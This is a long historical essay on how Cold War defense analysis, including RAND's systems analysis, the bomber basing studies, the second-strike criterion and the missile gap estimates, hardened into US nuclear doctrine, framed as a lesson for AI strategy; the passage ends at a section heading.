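# How early defense analysis frames could lock in the terms of AI strategy

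## Analytic frames, doctrine and Cold War systems analysis

Systems analysis compares different ways of reaching a goal by what each costs and achieves. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that began as an adviser to the US Air Force, developed it from the late 1940s, and in the 1960s it became the usual way of arguing about weapons in the Pentagon. Someone must first decide what question to ask, what to count and which adversary to measure against. Several such decisions from the early nuclear age became part of American doctrine, war plans and treaties, and some stayed there after the reasons for them had gone. Governments and researchers now make similar decisions about artificial intelligence (AI), often in the vocabulary of nuclear strategy.

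The counting of army divisions in Europe is a simple case. In the 1950s NATO, the Western alliance, measured the Soviet threat on land in divisions, the large formations into which armies organise their troops. Alain Enthoven, an economist who later ran the Pentagon's analysis office, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that the usual tables listed about 175 Soviet divisions and 16 American ones, a ratio of eleven to one. Yet the Soviet army had about two million men and the American army about one million. When Enthoven's analysts counted the soldiers of both alliances in central Europe, they found roughly equal numbers. A Soviet division was less than half the size of an American one with its supporting troops. Planners could do the arithmetic correctly and still find the West hopelessly outnumbered, because they had chosen the division as their unit.

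Counting divisions probably helped to make a defence without nuclear weapons look unaffordable. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961, told WGBH that in 1952 NATO set itself a goal of 92 divisions against the Soviet 175. By 1954 it was clear that the allies would not pay for them, so the American Secretary of State proposed nuclear weapons as a substitute, and the goal fell to 30. NATO's planners asked for 92 divisions and not 175 because they made some allowance for the larger Western division. Enthoven's account of a one-for-one count is therefore slightly oversimplified, and he was not a neutral source on his own office's work.

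An analytic frame is the choice of question, yardstick, unit and rival with which an analysis starts, and analysts make it before they calculate anything. Doctrine is an official statement of what forces or policies are for, which guides budgets, plans or rules. A frame has hardened, or locked in, when it passes a test with three parts:

1. Bodies other than its authors use it.
2. Officials have written it into budgets, laws, treaties or plans.
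3. It survives known evidence against it.

The last part matters most. Many frames become popular and official because they are useful, and a frame that people drop when the evidence goes against it was never locked in. The division count easily meets the first two parts, but the record on the third is mixed. Enthoven's office spent the 1960s replacing it with counts of men, guns and tanks, yet McNamara complained years later that the West still exaggerated the Soviet advantage.

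### Systems analysis at RAND

The method grew out of operations research, the use of scientists in the Second World War to solve ongoing military problems. British analysts worked out whether Atlantic convoys should be large or small, and whether patrol bombers flying at night should be black or white. They soon learned from combat whether they were right, as Watts points out in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (2017). The US Army Air Forces set up Project RAND in December 1945, at first inside the Douglas Aircraft Company, to keep scientists at work on such problems in peacetime. RAND's analysts had a harder job because they had to recommend weapons that the Air Force would use for ten or fifteen years, without combat to test their recommendations in the meantime.

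Fisher and Walker, in *Operations Research and the RAND Corporation*, define systems analysis as the systematic comparison of future courses of action by their expected costs, benefits and risks. An analyst states an objective, lists alternative ways of reaching it, chooses a criterion for ranking them, and then estimates the cost and effect of each, which is the only step that looks like mathematics.

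The first large study of this kind was the *Strategic Bombing Systems Analysis*, which Edwin Paxson's team at RAND finished in March 1950. The team assumed a fixed four-year budget and a fixed amount of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that makes an atomic bomb explode. They looked for the bombs and aircraft that would do the most damage in one opening strike on the Soviet Union, and ranked some 400,000 combinations by three ratios: damage for a fixed cost, damage per pound of aircraft lost, and damage per aircrew lost. The Air Force was already buying jets, but the best bomber by the first two ratios was a turboprop weighing about 107,000 pounds, and the best by the third was a turboprop of about 170,000 pounds.

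General George Kenney's staff at the Air University pointed out that jets would have come out ahead with a larger budget, and that the single-strike calculation gave no credit for bombers that survived to fly a second strike. The model also gave a Soviet fighter a 60 percent chance of shooting down a bomber from a position where fighters in the Second World War had managed about 2 percent. The Air Force rejected the turboprop, and Watts thinks the long life of the B-52, a jet that entered service in 1955 and still flies, vindicates that decision. It largely does, but Paxson could not have known how much the budget would grow. President Truman had held defence spending to $14.3 billion for fiscal 1950, and the Korean War took it past $47 billion a year later.

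The method did not require a narrow frame. In 1948 another RAND team, under the engineer James Lipp, had studied how to defend the United States against atomic air attack. Lipp's team began with the political premises that the central purpose of American policy must be to prevent a major war, and that American law and tradition ruled out a massive attack without warning. The team proposed no defence system and judged that money would do more good in a first-class intelligence service.

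Paxson's criterion did not become fixed, but the method spread. Air Force leaders who had rejected the recommendation saw that this kind of analysis, which looked scientifically rigorous, would help them in budget fights with the Navy.

### The criterion problem

An invented example shows how much the choice of criterion matters. An air force has $900 million to spend and a choice of two bombers. The light bomber costs $10 million and has a 50% chance of reaching its target. The heavy bomber costs $30 million and has a 90% chance. A bomber that reaches its target destroys it and returns, while one that doesn't is lost with its crew.

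| | Light bomber | Heavy bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft for $900 million | 90 | 30 |
| Targets destroyed in one strike | 45 | 27 |
| Crews lost in one strike | 45 | 3 |
| Targets destroyed per crew lost | 1 | 9 |
| Targets destroyed in four strikes by the survivors | 84 | 93 |

In one strike, the light bomber destroys more targets for a given budget, but the heavy bomber destroys nine times as many targets per crew lost. If the war lasts for four strikes, the heavy bomber also destroys more targets for the budget. Subtracting costs from gains requires deciding how many targets a crew is worth. In one strike, the light bomber destroys 18 more targets and loses 42 more crews, so it is the better choice only if a crew is worth less than 18/42, or about 0.43, of a target. Better data on engines or radar cannot determine how much a crew is worth.

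RAND's economists, led by Charles Hitch, called this the criterion problem. *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (Hitch and McKean, 1960), the book that made the method famous, gives it a whole chapter. Hitch and McKean wrote that the best system is, in principle, the one with the greatest excess of gains over costs, but that military gains and costs seldom have a common measure. They also warned against ratios of gains to costs, which hide how large each is. Any criterion is therefore a stand-in for what the decision-maker wants. *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (McKean, 1953) illustrates the danger of relying on a stand-in with a motorcycle policeman who judged his own speed by how fast he was closing on the car ahead. When the car suddenly accelerated away, he concluded that his motorcycle had stopped and got off to see what was wrong.

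Hitch (1953) complained in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* that analysts usually "solved" the problem of choosing a measure by adopting the first plausible one that came to mind. This complaint bears on every later case, and a measure chosen so casually can still end up in a budget. The leading practitioners did not expect better technique to fix the problem. James Schlesinger, a RAND economist who later became Secretary of Defense, wrote in *Systems Analysis and the Political Process* (1967) that measures of merit for the larger questions would always keep a substantial subjective element. Hitch, McKean and Schlesinger all supported systems analysis, and its critics have often repeated, less precisely, points that its inventors had already published.

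### Program budgeting and the Systems Analysis Office

McNamara brought the method into government in 1961. By his own account he knew little about defence, and he recruited Hitch from RAND as a tutor. Hitch then brought in Enthoven and Henry Rowen. Enthoven had joined RAND in 1956. According to the LBJ Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1968), he became Deputy Comptroller for Systems Analysis in 1961 and an Assistant Secretary of Defense in 1965.

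Until then, Enthoven recalled, the military chiefs had drawn up requirements without considering cost, while the Comptroller had managed the money and stayed out of requirements. McNamara's team joined the two by translating foreign policy aims into a military strategy, the strategy into forces and the forces into a budget. They did this through the Planning, Programming, and Budgeting System, or program budgeting, which grouped spending by military purpose across the services and projected it several years ahead. Enthoven's staff in the Systems Analysis Office checked the services' proposals against evidence about both American and Soviet forces. *How Much Is Enough?* (Enthoven and Smith, 1971) is the insiders' history of the system and the quarrels over it.

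A yardstick proposed in a RAND paper bound nobody, but once it was part of program budgeting, every service had to argue in its terms. Program budgeting also shifted power to McNamara. The political scientist Robert Art, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The false efficiency of systems analysis* (2021), observed that by demanding cost-effectiveness studies McNamara escaped the usual dependence on the experience of officers and career officials, since only his own small staff knew how to produce them. According to Acquisition Talk's *The issue of centralized control in defense budgeting* (2019), McKean came to fear that the system could lead to central control, the suppression of alternatives and the neglect of uncertainty. The government still extended program budgeting to most other departments in 1965.

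The division count gives the defenders a good answer. The officials with the most power to impose a frame dismantled that older one by asking what a division was. Wolf (1979), in *Resource Allocation and Defense Planning in Retrospect and Prospect*, judged that Hitch and McKean's book had held up remarkably well.

### The choices open in 1945–46

McNamara's analysts took for granted that the United States would keep a large nuclear arsenal and that its main purpose was deterrence, though neither had been obvious when World War II ended.

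Bernard Brodie made the case for deterrence first. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* describes him as a 35-year-old naval theorist at Yale who stopped working on sea power within days of Hiroshima and started a book on the atomic bomb. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, wrote that the purpose of the military had so far been to win wars, and that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." He argued that the bomb favours surprise, so a state that can use it without fear of retaliation in kind has a reason to attack. He concluded that the first step in American security must be to guarantee that retaliation. He added, in lines that Arms Control Wonk (2012) reprints, that the bomb might deter direct attacks on great powers without preventing the political crises from which wars usually grow.

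The other course was international control. In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, with a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority should own all fissile material. They thought inspecting national programmes would not be enough. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman sent to present the American plan at the United Nations that June, kept most of this. According to OSTI's *International Control*, his one major change was to add definite penalties for violators, which the great powers could not veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the authority could ensure that no one else could build any.

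The Soviet Union responded within days with its own plan. On 30 December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted the American version by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, *New York Herald Tribune*, 1946). Soviet opposition in the Security Council then blocked the American plan.

The Soviet delegate's stated objection was to losing the veto. The underlying reasons were the plan's sequence, which left the United States with a monopoly while everyone else submitted to control, and Stalin's own bomb project, which produced a test in August 1949. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that Moscow saw the plan as a way to cement American dominance. American sincerity is also doubtful. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that by mid-1946 the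 Truman administration had given up whatever hope it had in the scheme. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. This history counts against a simple account of lock-in, because mistrust between the two governments, rather than analysts' frames, closed off international control more than three years before Paxson's team finished its bombing study. The analysts did most of their work afterwards, within the options that remained.

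Brodie's problem of guaranteed retaliation remained, and it came with a vocabulary. A first strike is an attack meant to disarm the enemy. McNamara distinguished it from first use, which only means firing nuclear weapons before the other side does; a first strike must destroy so much of the opposing force that the surviving forces cannot do unacceptable damage in return. A second strike is the retaliation that survives such an attack. Counterforce means aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's military forces rather than its cities. Assured destruction is the ability to destroy a set share of an enemy's people and industry after absorbing its first strike. Declaratory policy is what a government says its strategy is, which may be quite different from its actual war plans. An arms agreement also needs a unit of account, the thing it counts, such as launchers or warheads.

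### Why early choices persist

Political science offers two accounts of why an early choice might outlast its reasons. The first is path dependence, which Paul Pierson brought from economics into the study of politics in a 2000 article. Each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction easier relative to the alternatives. People learn the rules, build organisations and careers around them and expect others to keep following them, and people who gain power from an arrangement use it to protect the arrangement. Some mistakes that markets would correct persist in politics because results are hard to judge and few officials stay long enough to benefit from a difficult change. Program budgeting, with its trained staffs and annual forms, fits this description well. The theory's weakness is that anything that lasts can look locked in, even if it lasts because it works. Showing path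 dependence therefore requires finding an alternative that was available at the time and known evidence that people set aside.

Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines how policymakers reason, using the American decision to send ground troops to Vietnam in 1965. Officials compared Vietnam with Korea, the appeasement of Hitler at Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu. Khong argued that leaders used such analogies to judge what kind of situation they faced, what was at stake and which options were likely to work. The Korean comparison favoured intervention, but gradual enough not to bring in China, and President Johnson chose roughly that. Officials kept to the comparison even when a colleague, George Ball, set out in detail how Vietnam differed from Korea. Sceptics reply that leaders pick a policy first and then look for an analogy to sell it. Khong's best evidence against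 them is that the same analogies appear in private deliberations, where there was no public to persuade.

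## The RAND bomber basing study and the test of surviving a first strike

Brodie had argued in 1946 that American security depended on guaranteed retaliation, but he offered no way to check whether a particular air force could deliver it. RAND found one through a study of airfields. In the summer of 1951 the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters in Washington, asked RAND how to choose its overseas bomber bases. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician new to RAND, took on the work and was later joined by Fred Hoffman, R. J. Lutz and Henry Rowen.

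The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bomber force, relied mainly on the B-47, a jet that could hit a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. Soviet industry lay 3,300 to more than 6,000 miles from SAC's American bases. Early in the study, in 1952, the team was comparing what each way of covering the gap would cost. For a B-47 bombing Leningrad, RAND's *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* gives 6.2 sorties a month at $2.3 million each with refuelling on the ground, and 6.3 at $8.6 million each with refuelling in the air.

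When the Soviet Union had few atomic bombs, the Air Force planned to keep most of its B-47s at home in peacetime and fly them to foreign bases when war broke out. Wohlstetter's team asked what would happen once the Soviets had plenty, which turned a question about airfields into one about whether the bombers would survive until the order to attack arrived. In 1952, General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked RAND to speed up the work. The team finished in 1953, briefed commanders widely, and published the full analysis in April 1954 as report R-266.

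### Four distances

In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (R-266), Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) judged a base by its distance from the targets, the best points for entering Soviet air defences, its source of supply, and the airfields from which Soviet bombers could attack it. They priced each distance separately, then combined the four.

Air refuelling looked very expensive for distant targets. Tankers need fuel to carry fuel, so costs rose in steps with distance. A B-47 force that could reach 3,600 miles cost three times as much as one that could reach 1,750, and one that could reach 5,200 miles cost ten times as much. Landing to refuel was far cheaper. A well-equipped refuelling base added about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a wing of B-47s, not counting the cost of defending the base.

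Overseas bases also gave bombers better entry points. Bombers flying straight from America crossed the northern border, where the Soviet Union could mass its fighters. Bases around the periphery would make it spread those fighters out, and bombers entering from the south could fly much of the route in darkness. Operating from foreign bases raised a wing's peacetime costs by more than 50 per cent, but the distance over which the bases had to be supplied made little difference.

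The fourth distance, from the bases to the points from which the Soviets could attack them, undid the case for basing bombers close to the enemy. A third of the planned overseas operating bases were within reach of Soviet light bombers, and all were within reach of medium bombers. Five-sixths of the overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea and would have had very little warning of an attack. A single 40-kiloton bomb, with roughly three times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, would destroy or badly damage at least 80 per cent of the aircraft parked on most bases, even if it missed by several thousand feet.

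Moving the bombers only part of the way back toward the United States did not help much. The danger dropped sharply only well inside the American radar network, where warning gave crews time to fly the aircraft off. The team estimated that one mass attack using 120 bombs against SAC bases in the United States could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers without adequate warning, but under 20 per cent with it.

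### Comparing the systems

Wohlstetter and his colleagues compared four ways of basing the same bombers. Two moved the bombers overseas for the war, to bases either near the Soviet Union or further back. The other two kept them in the United States between strikes and refuelled them either from tankers or during short stops at overseas bases. To test a strong version of the overseas system, the team gave it more radar, more dispersed parking and stronger defences than the Air Force had planned.

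The study compared basing systems by the cost of destroying most of a set of Soviet industrial targets, typically 100 aiming points, in the first two months of a war. The Soviet Union always struck first, and then the sides generally alternated. It committed 30 bombs of 100 kilotons to attacking the Strategic Air Command in the low case, 120 in the moderate case, and 240 in the high case. In the high case, it also made two strikes for each one by the overseas force. Each system's cost included enough extra bombers to replace the ones it would lose on the ground.

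| Soviet attack | | US bases, tankers | US bases, refuelling stops overseas | Operating bases overseas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | B-47s needed | 1,599 | 1,270 | 1,937 |
| | of which to replace losses on the ground | 22 | 40 | 580 |
| | Three-year cost, $ billion | 40.1 | 22.4 | 32.5 |
| Moderate | B-47s needed | 1,833 | 1,625 | 2,793 |
| | of which to replace losses on the ground | 256 | 395 | 1,500 |
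| | Three-year cost, $ billion | 45.9 | 26.4 | 47.1 |
| High | B-47s needed | 2,554 | 2,263 | 4,313 |
| | of which to replace losses on the ground | 977 | 913 | 3,020 |
| | Three-year cost, $ billion | 63.7 | 34.3 | 64.4 |

The refuelling-stop system did best in every comparison. Its bombers spent only two or three hours on an exposed base, at irregular times, so a Soviet attack would probably miss them. Bases moved partway back did worst in the main comparison, since they needed many tankers and still left their aircraft exposed. With a fixed budget of $40 billion and the moderate attack, the refuelling-stop system destroyed 501 targets, against 165 for the overseas system and 88 for the tanker system. When the team assumed stronger Soviet forces than each system was designed for, the totals fell to about 265, 67 and 13.

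The system that lost the smallest share of its bombers on the ground did not win in the low and moderate cases. Under the moderate attack, the tanker system lost about 14 per cent of its B-47s on the ground, the refuelling-stop system 24 per cent and the overseas system 54 per cent. The tanker system would have won if survival were the only criterion. R-266 instead counted bombers lost on the ground as part of the cost of bombing factories, so it still judged the systems by their offensive performance.

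Wohlstetter and colleagues knew that they had studied only one of the bomber force's several jobs. They wrote that overseas bases would work better against an advancing Soviet army, where targets change quickly, and that conventional bombing would require forward bases. They also noted that the force best at deterring a war might not be the best at winning one, a distinction the later work took up.

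### From bombing costs to the second strike

Missiles forced the change, because a long-range missile would arrive with almost no warning and evacuation would fail. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, calculated that about 150 Soviet missiles could destroy over 80 per cent of SAC's bombers with at least 95 per cent confidence. Their answer was concrete, and it exploited the poor aim they expected of the missiles. The chance that one missile destroys one aircraft is roughly

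P = 1 − (1/2)^((r/c)²)

where r is the distance at which the explosion is lethal and c is the distance from the target within which half the missiles land. They took c to be three nautical miles, about 18,000 feet. A 500-kiloton warhead destroys a bomber in the open at 17,400 feet, so P is nearly one half. A shelter built to resist 55 pounds per square inch cuts r to 3,600 feet and P to about 3 per cent. A much tougher shelter, which nobody had yet designed, would cut r to 600 feet and P to less than a tenth of 1 per cent. A preliminary test suggested that the same protection would work for missiles on the ground.

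Two years later the team returned to the wider problem in RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), known as R-290. It opens with deterrence, and the industrial bombing campaign is no longer central. RAND had looked at SAC forces that were larger and better than the Soviet force before an attack, and found that what survived was nearly powerless. RAND therefore dismissed matching the Russians plane for plane as "irrelevant to the problem of deterrence".

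An enemy considering an attack has to weigh the retaliation that would follow, and only the bombers that survive can retaliate. A force of 1,000 bombers that would be cut to 50 therefore deters him less than a force of 300 that would be cut to 200. Worse, RAND concluded that a large unprotected force would invite attack, because it threatens him as long as he waits and can do little to him once he has struck.

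RAND recommended some fifty measures, among them a longer radar line, alternate airfields, faster decisions and shelters, which together would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defence. RAND offered no view on how many bombers the country needed, but argued that the measures were worth their cost at every force size it had examined. It also rejected striking the Soviet Union first as a solution. It reasoned that an American government would need time to reach such a decision, and that meanwhile the secret might leak and an unprotected SAC would be exposed.

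These reports were for officials. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) took the argument to the public, first as a RAND paper and then in *Foreign Affairs* in early 1959. Wohlstetter wrote that the shock of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957, had almost worn off and that Western policy was drifting back to its old assumptions, chiefly that two sides with hydrogen bombs automatically deter each other.

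Wohlstetter replied that a deterrent must operate safely and affordably for years in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy its targets despite any civil protection. Failure at any one of these steps is enough to prevent a second strike, and a prewar count of bombs measures none of them.

### What the Air Force took from it

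The larger claims for the study come mostly from people close to it. In *Nuclear Heuristics*, a collection of writings by Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta, Zarate and Sokolski (2009) credit the Wohlstetters' circle with the distinction between first and second strikes, "fail-safe" procedures for bombers and the basing of missiles in hardened silos. In *Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, RAND's history of its air base research, Vick and Ashby count the foundations of deterrence theory among that research's achievements in the 1950s. They add that RAND sometimes saw threats to the bases before its sponsors did.

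R-266 supports a more modest view of RAND's influence. Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote that the existing programme already had many elements of the system they preferred and was moving closer to it. The Air Force already planned to fly its heavy bombers from home and use foreign bases mainly as stops. It had an evacuation plan, and RAND would have chosen most of the same overseas sites. For the B-47s, the Air Force began to move away from relying solely on overseas operating bases early in 1954, about a year after RAND's first summary report. That timing fits the claim that RAND changed the Air Force's mind, but it also fits the possibility that the Air Force was adjusting to the growing Soviet stockpile, which its own analysts were studying too.

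Two years after R-266, RAND still judged that SAC could not evacuate its bombers in time. From late 1957 SAC kept a growing share of them on fifteen-minute alert. This was in the spirit of RAND's advice, but by then the prospect of Soviet missiles was also pushing SAC to do so.

The Air Force flatly rejected the recommendation the team cared about most. Brodie writes in his 1978 essay *The Development of Nuclear Strategy* that RAND had concluded that the cheapest protection was a concrete shelter for each bomber, slightly below ground. Air Force officers compared this to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany bypassed in 1940. They preferred to keep bombers in the air or, better still, to hit the enemy before he took off. Brodie says Wohlstetter wrote his article out of frustration at this refusal.

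On this record the study probably hastened a change in how SAC used its foreign bases, but it had a much larger effect on how people argued about nuclear forces. Once officials accepted that only weapons able to survive a first strike count, every later proposal had to pass that test.

### Whether motive matters

Critics complained that the test assumed an attacker without examining why he would attack. Patrick Blackett, the physicist who had led much of Britain's wartime operations research, objected in 1961 that such calculations omitted most of what governments weigh before starting a war. The political scientist Philip Green argued in *Deadly Logic* (1966) that the analysts had never established their central premise, that Soviet leaders would strike once the losses looked bearable.

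Brodie came to a similar view, although he had called for a protected retaliatory force before anyone at RAND did. He wrote in 1978 that the balance had never been delicate and could not be. He thought Wohlstetter had not supplied a motive strong enough to overcome people's reluctance to take monumental risks and commit acts that everyone detests. He considered an attack without a preceding crisis too unlikely to justify spending much money on. The late 1940s support his view, since the United States could then have bombed the Soviet Union without fear of retaliation in kind but did not.

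RAND could answer with the example of Pearl Harbor, which Roberta Wohlstetter was then studying. On 26 November 1941 an American Army staff conference discussed a Japanese attack and thought it improbable because it would be too risky for Japan. Japanese planners had spent months debating whether their chances were 60–40 or 40–60. Most of them leaned towards the worse figure, and they went ahead anyway. This shows that governments sometimes accept bad odds, but not that they would do so with their own cities at stake, which was Brodie's point.

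The better reply doesn't depend on the attacker being greedy. Wohlstetter and Hoffman observed in 1954 that if each side's bombers can survive only by going first, both sides become "trigger happy", since any delay risks letting the enemy go first. Suppose a leader in a crisis believes that the other side is about to attack with probability p, and that otherwise the crisis will pass. His country would lose L if it were struck first, and F if it struck first, because some enemy weapons would survive. If he waits, his expected loss is pL, so striking first looks better when p is greater than F/L.

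Suppose a country would lose F if it struck first and L if the enemy did. If the enemy's bombers are sitting in the open, F might be a tenth of L, and a 10 per cent suspicion that the enemy will attack is enough to make striking first look sensible, even if neither leader wants war. If most of the bombers would survive a first strike, F is nearly as large as L, and striking first would look sensible only if an enemy attack were nearly certain.

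In this calculation, the inhibitions Brodie described add to F, the horror of having started the war, and they could be very large. The disagreement is therefore about how much anyone should rely on them in the worst week of a crisis. His confidence that political warning would come does not settle this, because in a crisis the warning has already come. But RAND's statement that it would become "imperative" for the enemy to strike goes well beyond what its analysis could show. Brodie himself still wanted to reduce the share of the force that a surprise attack could destroy. That part of the criterion survives the criticism, and it justifies a protected force, but it does not show that the balance was ever close to tipping.

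### Options opened and closed

Underground missile silos, submarines and airborne alert all became important ways to protect the force, and each had sponsors besides RAND. The Air Force had refused concrete shelters for bombers but accepted concrete silos for missiles. SAC was still reluctant, and its commander, General Curtis LeMay, consistently ranked ballistic missiles last among its funding priorities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Navy started the Polaris missile submarine in 1956, two years before Wohlstetter's article, and a submarine was almost certain to survive a first strike. The Air Force itself preferred airborne alert, which kept some armed B-52s flying around the clock. The alert lasted until January 1968, when a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland.

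The criterion counted heavily against unprotected missiles near the Soviet border. The United States was then placing such missiles, Thor and Jupiter, in Britain, Italy and Turkey. A general had argued that they posed a dilemma for the Soviet Union, since missiles fired at America would give the overseas bases time to fire back. Wohlstetter (1960), in *On the Value of Overseas Bases*, worked through the timing. A missile from Vladivostok would take 24 minutes to reach San Francisco, and radar in Alaska would detect it after 11. To land at the same moment, a second missile aimed at Okinawa would leave Vladivostok three minutes after the radar detection. In those three minutes the Americans would have to read the radar, decide on world war, send the order, launch from Okinawa and hit Vladivostok, though the flight alone would take much longer. The United States deployed Thor and Jupiter anyway,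 and withdrew them in 1963.

Wohlstetter used the same reasoning against firing any missile on radar warning alone, because a missile, unlike a bomber, cannot be recalled. He also rejected "minimum deterrence", the view that a small force able to hit some cities was enough, because he thought a dependable second strike was hard to build and because even a good deterrent might fail. Comparisons of arsenal size should have fallen out of use too, but they returned almost at once in the dispute over a missile gap. R-266's calculation left out measures aimed at Soviet intentions, so a treaty that made both governments less afraid would not have improved any basing system's score.

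Silos protected missiles only if attacking missiles were inaccurate enough. By 1978, according to Brodie, half of the American missiles fired over about 4,000 miles would land well within 300 yards of the target. If c is 300 yards (900 feet), the 1954 formula gives a 500-kiloton warhead a 27 per cent chance of destroying the toughest shelter and a near certainty of destroying the ordinary one. A missile carrying several such warheads could threaten several silos. Officials responded by looking for ways to defend the silos, including an expensive system of anti-missile missiles.

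Brodie thought the test of surviving a first strike was now being misapplied. RAND had devised it for the whole retaliatory force, but it had become a test for each part. Only about 23 per cent of American strategic warheads were on land-based missiles. Submarines and bombers carried another seven or eight thousand, and an attacker who destroyed every silo would still face them.

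## The missile gap and the idea of an arms race

RAND's studies of bomber bases gave officials good reason to distrust comparisons of arsenal size, since a large force parked in the open could be worth less than a small protected one. Still, between 1957 and 1961 American politicians argued about nuclear strategy mostly by comparing how many missiles each side would soon have.

The missile gap came soon after the same argument about bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, Soviet pilots flew what looked like a large number of new heavy bombers past Western observers, apparently by circling with the same few aircraft. American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have several hundred by the end of the decade, and in 1956 Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had asked for, mainly to buy B-52s faster. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet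 Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), a once-secret forecast by the intelligence agencies, put the Soviet heavy bomber force at 135. By then attention had moved to the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which the Soviet Union first tested in August 1957, two months before Sputnik.

### The Gaither report

In April 1957 the National Security Council, which advises the president, ordered several studies of civil defence. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, one panel was to examine how a federal shelter programme would fit with other proposals, and more than ninety people took part. Its chairman was H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who also chaired RAND's trustees. The panel widened the question to whether the United States could deter and survive a nuclear attack, and it heard Wohlstetter's findings about the bombers. It delivered its report,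 *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), on 7 November, five weeks after Sputnik.

James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, presented the panel's main claim to the Council, according to minutes in an online archive run by ICAAD, a human rights organisation. The panel believed that a surprise missile attack could cripple the American bomber force in 1959–60, when the United States might not yet have many ICBMs of its own. RAND had studied the same problem, and the direct remedies were again better warning, dispersal and alert. The panel also proposed increasing the first American ICBM force from 80 to 600, although the earliest missiles would stand above ground and be easier to destroy than a bomber on alert. Including shelters, the programme would have cost about $44 billion over five years, more than a year's defence budget.

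Eisenhower rejected the shelters and thought much of the rest of the panel's proposals unnecessary. ICAAD's records show that he did tell the Pentagon to study further measures against the estimated Soviet missile force, and he soon asked Congress for over $1 billion extra for warning radars, bomber dispersal and missiles. Officials worried about what allies would think if the panel's timetable became public, but newspapers had the gist of it by Christmas. When Congress printed the full text, the Joint Committee on Defense Production (1976) ranked it with Wohlstetter's *Foreign Affairs* article among the documents that had most influenced American strategic thinking.

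### What the estimates assumed

The panel's timetable depended on how fast the Soviet Union could build missiles, and American intelligence had almost no evidence about that. In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (December 1957), the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs about a year after its first ten, and 500 after two or three years. They called ten missiles a "first operational capability" and 500 a "substantial" one, and noted that both definitions were arbitrary. *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, a CIA summary, put the date for 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1962.

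These figures described what Soviet industry could do if the leadership wanted it. The agencies repeated them in their August 1958 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, with a footnote explaining that the numbers were "selected arbitrarily" to measure capacity and did not represent probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles. They also admitted they had no direct evidence that the Soviets were preparing to produce or deploy the missile. Readers repeated the numbers without the footnote. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* still gives 100 missiles by 1960 as a CIA projection, beside an Air Force figure of 500.

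By February 1960 the agencies wanted a real forecast, and they based it partly on what a Soviet attack would require. They assumed a certain accuracy and reliability for the Soviet missile, counted SAC's bases and the American missile sites, and calculated that the Soviet Union would need 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 to be very sure of severely damaging the bases and the unprotected sites. This was RAND's calculation done from the attacker's side. Only a crash programme could produce so many missiles, and the agencies saw no sign of one. They also expected that airborne bombers, submarines and some of the protected missiles would retaliate even after such an attack. They forecast 140 to 200 missiles for mid-1961. Air Force intelligence credited the Soviet missile with better performance and thought 185 might be enough. It expected 640 by mid-1963 because it believed that Soviet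 leaders wanted "decisive military superiority".

Six months later, the agencies wrote in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* that the calculated requirement varied too much with its assumptions to be a reliable guide. Instead, they drew up three hypothetical Soviet programmes, and each agency picked the one it found most plausible. They still could not positively identify any operational launch site beyond the test range. Army intelligence objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

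| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, majority | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| September 1961, majority | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | 50 | 250 |

The mid-1961 figures for August 1960 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, always gave the highest number. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. McNamara told WGBH that the Air Force had misread thin data and had not meant to mislead anyone. That is plausible, since officers trained to think about missile attack would naturally expect one. The Air Force's high guesses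 would also prove more accurate later in the decade.

### The campaign and the satellites

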